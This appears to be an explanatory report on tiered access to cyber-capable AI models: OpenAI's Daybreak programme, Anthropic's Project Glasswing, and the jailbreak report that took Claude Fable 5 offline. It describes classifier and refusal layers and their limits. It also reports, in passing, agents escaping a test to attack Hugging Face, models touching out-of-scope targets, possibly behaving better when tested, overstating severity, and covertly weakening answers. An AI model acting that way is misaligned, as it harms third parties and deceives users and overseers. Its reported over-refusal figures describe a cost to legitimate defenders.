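In February, individuals went through an automated identity check, and OpenAI let a few organizations use more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited both groups from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorized tests.

On April 14, OpenAI added access levels for users willing to give more evidence that they were defenders. Those in the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could analyze compiled programs without their source code. Analysts need this ability because they rarely have the source code of suspected malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, found the announcement "difficult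 to follow" and noted that Persona, which also checks IDs for Anthropic, processed the photos of applicants' documents.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7 as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the preview was trained mainly to refuse less and was not expected to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI then had three options for users: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It launched Daybreak around these options the same month. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's approach to its tightly restricted Mythos model.

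The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released on June 22, was more capable as well as more permissive. It scored 39.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, compared with about 26 percent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Approving the wrong customer was therefore a more serious mistake than with the preview.

On August 10, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and the names Blue and Red for two levels of access. Blue was roughly the old trusted access to general-purpose models, and Red was access to the Cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in testing.

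Red became more important after OpenAI released Astra in September. Blue users got Astra with standard safeguards, and only Red access reduced the model's refusals. OpenAI later applied the same rule to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. On November 5, it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

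### Two layers of refusal

Safety classifiers or the model's own refusal training can stop a security request, and users can often tell which one did. OpenAI says the classifiers produce a warning or an error code, while a model that refuses writes a reply and may offer a safer alternative.

Blue mainly affects the classifiers. To change what the model itself refuses, OpenAI has to train it differently, which is one purpose of the Cyber models. OpenAI can also give a single model more than one refusal boundary, as it did when it trained Astra to be stricter with flagged users.

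In August, OpenAI published an internal test that shows how much each layer matters for advanced work. The requests involved combining flaws into a complete attack, getting past login systems, turning limited access to a computer into greater control over it, and similar tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | What is different | Requests completed |
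|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | Looser classifiers | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | Looser classifiers and a more permissive model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | Looser classifiers and a still more permissive model | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, Blue would unlock about five more. The main obstacle was Sol itself, which refused almost all of these requests even without the classifiers. Blue still helps when the model would answer but a classifier would have stopped it, which can happen in ordinary work such as analyzing malware or checking a patch. OpenAI's test concentrated on requests that the general-purpose model itself refuses.

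One example was a request for a program that would bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt cookies from the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may be able to enter accounts without a password. A red team might want such a program to show a client what an intruder could steal. Sol refused the request both with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

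The 95 percent figure measures how readily the model responds. It doesn't measure how often the answers work or how well the model distinguishes defenders from attackers. A criminal who stole a Red customer's login could send the same requests and would probably get many of the same answers. OpenAI therefore depends much more on vetting and account security for Red than for an ordinary ChatGPT account.

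### One request at three levels

OpenAI's May announcement includes an example that is similar to the penetration tester's request. It concerns a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. React's developers warned about the flaw in December 2025. Attackers could use it to run their own code on a vulnerable server, so a company that had installed the fix would want to test whether it worked.

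Suppose an unverified user asks GPT-5.5 to write a working demonstration of the flaw and document it. A classifier may flag the conversation, in which case the user sees a suggestion to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Otherwise, the model declines to write an exploit and offers to help look for outdated software or signs of an attack. That help could let the company find the servers that need the fix, but it wouldn't show that a repaired server can withstand the attack.

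GPT-5.5 gave a user with trusted access, the level that became Blue, the demonstration, which included a deliberately vulnerable server, an exploit for it, and instructions for running both. The model itself had sometimes refused this request when the user was unverified, so approval seems to have affected the model's behavior as well as the classifiers.

The user then asked the model to try the exploit on a live website and get basic information about its operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but offered to check whether the user's own systems might be exposed and to help plan the upgrades. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which later came under Red, wrote a tool for the attack and checked it on a test server. It broke in and read the operating system's version number.

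As of late November, a Blue user would have to choose the right model to get the first demonstration. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests with Blue, but Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol normally keep their standard safeguards, so they may refuse requests that the less capable GPT-6 Sol accepts. OpenAI now suggests that new business customers test their access with a version of the same request. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* defines a successful result as a demonstration that works on a vulnerable local copy and fails on a patched one. OpenAI does not guarantee this result, even for approved customers.

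A Red organization could also ask GPT-5.6-Cyber to test a live site, but OpenAI's approval of the organization doesn't prove that the site's owner agreed to the test. OpenAI requires customers to have permission for each system they test and relies on monitoring to catch those who don't. In June, it said it planned to collect more information about the systems customers operate or protect. It could then check a target against those systems instead of relying on the customer's word.

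### The rules in late November 2026

The table combines rules from OpenAI's Daybreak help page and its onboarding and troubleshooting guides. OpenAI had updated all three within about two weeks, and they may have changed since.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults with an eligible paid plan, companies and governments | Businesses and enterprises | Organizations with Red |
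| What OpenAI checks | A person's identity and account security, or an organization's identity and suitability | The organization's identity, plus its suitability for Red | The organization's suitability for this model |
| Login and network rules | A physical security key for each individual applicant | Single sign-on, meaning employees log in through their employer's system | Single sign-on; API requests must come from approved network addresses by default |
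| General-purpose models with reduced refusals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | The Blue models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Same as Red |
| Cyber models | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-5.5-Cyber only for customers who already had it | GPT-6 Cyber as well |
| Still forbidden | Testing systems without permission, malicious use, sharing or reselling access, use in customer-facing products | Same | Same |

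As an exception, Blue users whose organization also has Red can get reduced refusals on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not on the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on February 1, 2027.

Independent researchers cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI's August announcement said approved individuals could get either level. A few individuals may still have Red as exceptions. A researcher who joins a company with Red can use it through the employer, so the employer partly decides who needs it.

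Organizations go through a "Know Your Business" check. Persona contacts the person named on the application and asks for information about the organization. OpenAI then reviews whether the organization is eligible and suitable, and can consider its cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do, and whether it is a government entity or works on behalf of one. This goes beyond the general ID check for developers, which does not require an organization to have security work to do. Buying a larger contract does not guarantee approval.

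#### Security keys and the off switch

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key because a thief who takes over a vetted account can bypass the checks its owner passed. The key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present. An attacker cannot copy it with a fake login page, as they could a password. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the credential must stay on the security key.

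OpenAI first announced a deadline of September 1, but its help page later gave existing users until October 1. Users who remove their only qualifying key, or turn off the stricter account settings that OpenAI requires, can lose access to Daybreak. To regain it, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. Users who lose every login method and recovery key may permanently lose their account.

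Users who follow the rules can still lose access because of OpenAI's mistakes. The company removed an undisclosed number of individual users from Blue after fixing a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to reapply under its current rules. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

Security keys protect logins but not API keys, such as the one that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole to misuse Claude. Under OpenAI's network rule for GPT-6 Cyber, a thief with a copied API key would normally also have to send requests from one of the customer's approved network addresses. Someone already inside the customer's network could still use a stolen key.

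OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, even after it approves a customer. An administrator has to enable them for selected employees or API projects. The employee then turns on a switch in Codex, or a developer specifies the access level in an API request. An employee can leave the switch off for ordinary programming, so that the model does not have looser safeguards than the task needs.

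The switch does little to stop a hijacker, who can also turn it on. It also makes refusals more confusing for honest users, who may have chosen the wrong model, used an API key from the wrong project, forgotten to turn on the switch, or asked for something OpenAI blocks at every level.

#### Data retention

Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to request separately. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit the use of its more permissive models with zero data retention, especially when customers reach the models through another company's platform and OpenAI cannot easily see who they are.

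OpenAI generally requires API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing, a safeguard it announced with the model. This lets OpenAI offer the model to customers with very sensitive data while keeping its safety checks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites CyberScoop as reporting that customers can still opt out of having their Daybreak use become training data.

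### Serving customers through partners

An approved organization may use Daybreak only for its own internal security work. For example, it may test a supplier's system if the supplier agrees, but it may not let the supplier use the model. It also may not build the model into a product for customers. OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" as well, so a firm that sells penetration tests appears to need a separate arrangement, even though OpenAI wants to help penetration testers.

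In June, OpenAI created the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which let security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services. Their customers could not use the model directly. The first partners included CrowdStrike, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and NCC Group. In August, OpenAI let partners apply for Blue or Red, depending on their work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as agreed limits on each test, activity logs and human oversight.

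OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the program's current page, describes two ways to participate. A partner can build the model into a product that performs a limited set of tasks. Sophos, for instance, uses OpenAI's models to check whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses it finds in customers' systems. Alternatively, the partner's own staff can operate the model and give the customer only the results.

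This lets a small company benefit from a model that it might never get approval to use. OpenAI, however, has to trust its partners to know their customers and confirm that those customers own the systems being tested. Anthropic faces a similar difficulty when cloud companies sell access to Claude. OpenAI's partners have a narrower job, though, and many test customers' systems for a living. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval.

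### GPT-6 Cyber and its limits

OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber on Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol developed 166 with the same testing system. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

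Blue and Red again differed sharply in a test of remote attacks. Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent. Its only failure was an exploit it couldn't get to work, which implies the test had about 20 tasks. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so its refusals reflect OpenAI's access rules and don't show whether it could have done the work.

OpenAI also tested more permissive models with Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a test at a mock power plant, where a model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the devices that protect electrical equipment. OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests.

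OpenAI added controls for GPT-6 Cyber that monitor whether the model's actions go beyond what the user has authorized, look for emerging kinds of misuse, and block some high-risk requests. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, these include requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The company also recommends that customers run the model in isolated environments and have people review risky actions.

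These controls have to deal with mistakes by the model as well as dishonest users. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI based a test called ExploitGym Honeypot on that incident. In that test, the model has to exploit one target and leave alone a service outside the permitted scope.

GPT-6 Cyber touched the forbidden service in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber had no violations when given the safety instructions OpenAI supplies at deployment.

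This result is less reassuring than it looks because GPT-6 Cyber had practice with a similar situation. Its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of CyberScoop's report. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result. ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparations for cyber risks, told journalists that this remained a concern.

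The test also assumes that the user has described the permitted scope honestly. A model could follow its instructions and still attack a hospital if a user falsely claimed to have the hospital's permission. OpenAI needs customer checks and monitoring to address such false claims, however well the model performs on the scope test.

### Does Blue leave defenders behind?

Some security researchers think OpenAI has been too cautious with Blue. They say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

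The completion-rate test supports part of this complaint. A Blue user who needs to show that several flaws add up to a serious attack will usually get a refusal, while an attacker with an altered open model may not. The rules for Astra and its successors strengthen the complaint, because Blue users can ask these models security questions but get reduced refusals only from less capable models. Independent researchers cannot solve this problem by applying for Red.

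An open model that never refuses may be worse at security work, since RUSI found in June that closed models kept a lead in the hardest exploit work. Much defensive work also doesn't require a permissive model. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in one of OpenAI's August tests, on finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. Sol with Blue also did best on a difficult exploit-writing test under the standard step limit. The Next Web concluded that the specialist Cyber model was better at a narrow offensive task but not at everything related to it.

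GPT-6 Cyber weakens this defense of Blue because it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Red customers with access to GPT-6 Cyber therefore have a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

OpenAI justifies the limits by saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, from malicious users or from the model's own behavior, and that attempts to misuse AI are increasing. Individuals also have no employer to supervise or answer for them. That is a good reason for stricter checks, but a weaker one for refusing to consider individuals at all, since some have years of public work and references that OpenAI could check.

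In April, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted clear criteria and automated checks to decide access. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that access should reach defenders broadly but grow with trust and safeguards. The current rules are closer to the second position. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure objectively and favors large, well-known companies.

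Cost is also an obstacle to access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical help for organizations that cannot easily afford these tools, such as government agencies and essential services. Because the program addresses cost, it does little for a researcher who has trouble qualifying for access.

OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse fewer requests from Blue users, which would answer some of the complaint. It could test the rest of the complaint by giving the same defensive tasks to two groups of experienced researchers, one using Blue and the other using the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the Blue group found and fixed more flaws, the refusals would be annoying but not much of a disadvantage. If the Blue group did worse because its members could not demonstrate their findings, OpenAI would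 have a strong reason to let some individuals apply for Red.

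## Project Glasswing, access by invitation

OpenAI lets organizations apply for its least restricted security models, but Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organizations so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's program announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions more than 40 other organizations without naming them.

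### What the model could do

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

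Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. The model's ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for such work, and other AI companies were pursuing the same general improvements.

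The UK AI Security Institute's independent test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

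*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It therefore limited access to Mythos Preview while it prepared to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

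Partners were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, and test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic described the kind of organization it wanted but did not publish pass-or-fail criteria. The organizations in the first group built or maintained critical software. Maintainers of open-source projects could ask for access through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

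On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries that were poorly represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate is the closest Anthropic came to a numerical criterion, but it did not explain the figure or describe the partners that fell below it.

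Anthropic declined to name the additional members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model, as Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) also reported. Anthropic did not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot compare them with the login rules that Google and OpenAI publish for their vetted customers. It also did not disclose whom it had turned down.

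The US government had some influence over the size of the group. In April, the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The June expansion was about twice as large as the April plan. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close work with the government and others, but did not say what had changed officials' minds or whether they had approved individual members.

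Vetting 50 partners did not keep everyone else out. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on April 23 that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had apparently not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

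An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Most had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

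Anthropic reported the 10,000 flaws only as a single total. It did not break them down by partner, or say who had rated their severity or how many the partners had fixed. Software companies usually keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install a fix, so some of this secrecy protected the public. Partners' agreements with Anthropic also contained confidentiality terms, which the partners had requested. Anthropic loosened these terms in May to let partners share findings outside the program, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

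More data exist for a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, which include findings from other Claude models. On November 2, it showed:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
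| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The reported total includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent without outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. A patch protects only users who install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals had fallen since October because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

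The number of patches is low largely because volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Several told Anthropic in May that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can often fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The 629 patches and the partners' 10,000 flaws are in different software, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful patch rate.

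Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with the ledger the company publishes alongside it. In September, the dashboard showed 421 patches, but the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By November, Garrity counted 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had partly automated the ledger and not reviewed it enough.

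He also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic's early evidence was more favorable, with its contractors agreeing exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports in April. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. About nine in ten were real flaws, but the reviewers confirmed the rating for only 62.4 percent. The partners' total of 10,000 could also be inflated if they relied on the model's own ratings.

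In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May results. He complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The British tests show that Mythos had a clear lead over other models in carrying out attacks, but that is a different skill, so the tests do not settle how much better it was at finding flaws.

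### The case for a small group

Inviting partners was quick because Anthropic did not have to build a system for judging thousands of applicants. Several partners had already been using the model for weeks when Anthropic announced the program. A fix by Apple or Microsoft can also reach a huge number of people who will never use Mythos.

A small group is also easier to supervise. With 50 known organizations, Anthropic can contact someone responsible for an account if it sees unusual activity. This mattered more for Mythos Preview than for an ordinary model because Anthropic did not yet trust its safeguards to stop a malicious user.

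The main argument for limiting access was that it would give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could benefit first if companies released such models carelessly. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released its Critical-rated GPT-6 Astra sooner than that, in September, about five months after Glasswing began.

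Partners that could fix their own products quickly benefited a lot from those five months, but open-source projects benefited less. Two months after Astra's release, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Someone else could still find the unpatched flaws with a newer model.

### Who was left out

Even critics saw some sense in starting with the big vendors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) noted that language models perform best on material resembling their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel. The companies responsible for that software could use the model well and should patch first. But it also argued that this approach left a gap in less familiar software, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew one of these fields could supply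 the expertise the model lacked. Defenders would need specialists too, and many work at universities or small firms that had no access.

The program also left out many critical open-source projects, according to Daniel Stenberg, who is cited in Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Industry Is Having Five Conversations About Glasswing* and maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use. The article also points out that the partners were among the companies best equipped to defend themselves. A small manufacturer benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but Microsoft won't check the software that runs the manufacturer's machines.

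Other countries objected too. The first partners were mostly American, although the UK AI Security Institute was allowed to test the model. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks and infrastructure relied on. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a decision that Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were still negotiating the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

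CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that an EU agency had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. It wanted the EU to develop its own ability to test such models. CEPA, another think tank, put more of the blame on Europe. It suggested that Anthropic may have wanted to avoid bringing the model under the EU's AI Act, which allows large fines, and that Washington no longer fully trusted its European allies. Anthropic gave neither reason in its June announcement, and promised to expand much further outside the United States.

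All these complaints raise the question of why a private company should decide whose systems get protected first. Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but wrote that people who might suffer from its mistakes had no say in its choices. He called for independent audits, published performance data and funded access for researchers. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* observed that the company sells Claude Security as protection against the kind of attack that Glasswing publicizes.

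Anthropic agreed with part of this criticism. It wrote in April that an independent body, including public and private organizations, might eventually be the best home for such work. In June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools, and said it was working on safeguards that would allow a general release. Anthropic thus accepted that access could not stay limited to a small invited group. But it did not offer the organizations it had passed over a way to learn why or to challenge the decision, which it could have done without giving anyone else the model.

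### Wider access by August

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5, which it had to suspend temporarily in June under a US government order. It also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, which blocked dual-use security work. On August 21, Anthropic announced several ways for more defenders to benefit from Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

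The main idea was to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Customers on Claude Enterprise plans could now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but could not ask Mythos to write an exploit. A person had to approve each patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way, much as OpenAI's partners do with its models.

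This makes misuse harder, but a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits. Anthropic says Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns. But anyone can copy an open-source project, and Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it checks ownership.

Anthropic created a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, to help organizations patch widely used open-source projects and automate some of the work. The credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches but not for volunteers to review them, and the shortage of reviewers was a large part of the problem in May. In April, Anthropic donated a much smaller amount, $4 million, to open-source security groups, which could spend it on people.

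Anthropic also planned to let security teams apply for access to Mythos-class models through its Cyber Verification Program, which already loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for approved users. It continued to add Glasswing members with the US government, focusing on critical infrastructure. On October 6, it opened the expanded program and announced that existing Glasswing members would move into one of the program's tiers.

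## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, two months after inviting the first Glasswing partners to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Three days later, it switched Fable 5 off for every customer. The US government had learned of a jailbreak and ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model, which Anthropic could not do without shutting out everyone else. Customers regained access on July 1, after Anthropic added a classifier that also blocked harmless requests more often.

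### One model under two names

Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners, for whom Anthropic removed the classifiers on security work. Anthropic continued this arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026).

When a classifier flagged a Fable request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. A Fable user who asked for such an exploit would get help from Opus 4.8 at best. But Fable had all of Mythos 5's abilities, with classifiers restricting access to them, so a user who got past the classifiers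 might reach a model that Anthropic otherwise gave only to vetted partners.

Anthropic screens security requests in two stages, much as OpenAI does. Software checks the model's activations in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When Anthropic ran an exploit-writing test called ExploitBench on Fable, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work by then.

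Other classifiers covered biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. At launch, Fable redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards were too broad but preferred to release the model sooner and narrow the safeguards later.

After Fable's return, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort security requests:

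| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
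| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing malware | Allow |

A request to show that a flaw is exploitable falls into the high-risk category even when it comes from an honest penetration tester. Anthropic has a separate verification program for these professionals. Whether Anthropic wants to block a search for flaws also depends on what other companies have released. It wants to block the search if only Fable can find the flaw, but thinks defenders should have Fable's help once several widely available models can find it too.

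Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block some requests it considered harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A classifier needs a cutoff somewhere between clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests, and setting it closer to the safe end lets fewer dangerous requests through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users, because someone who asks for help with a speech will rarely trigger a security classifier. On Terminal-Bench, which tests practical command-line work, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Some of those tasks may have involved security, but the result suggests that programmers were affected far more often than the average user.

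In the Claude apps, a flagged user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice that the model was switched. Flagged developers on the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' clouds. Business customers could no longer use these models with zero data retention. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted the records to catch attacks spread over many requests and to study new jailbreaks. The company later said the change had "real costs" with customers.

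### Limits that users could not see

The first public dispute about Fable was over its deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic disclosed in the original 319-page system card that Fable would give these answers without telling the user. Anthropic already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It feared that Fable would speed up developers whose models might be just as dangerous and have weaker safeguards.

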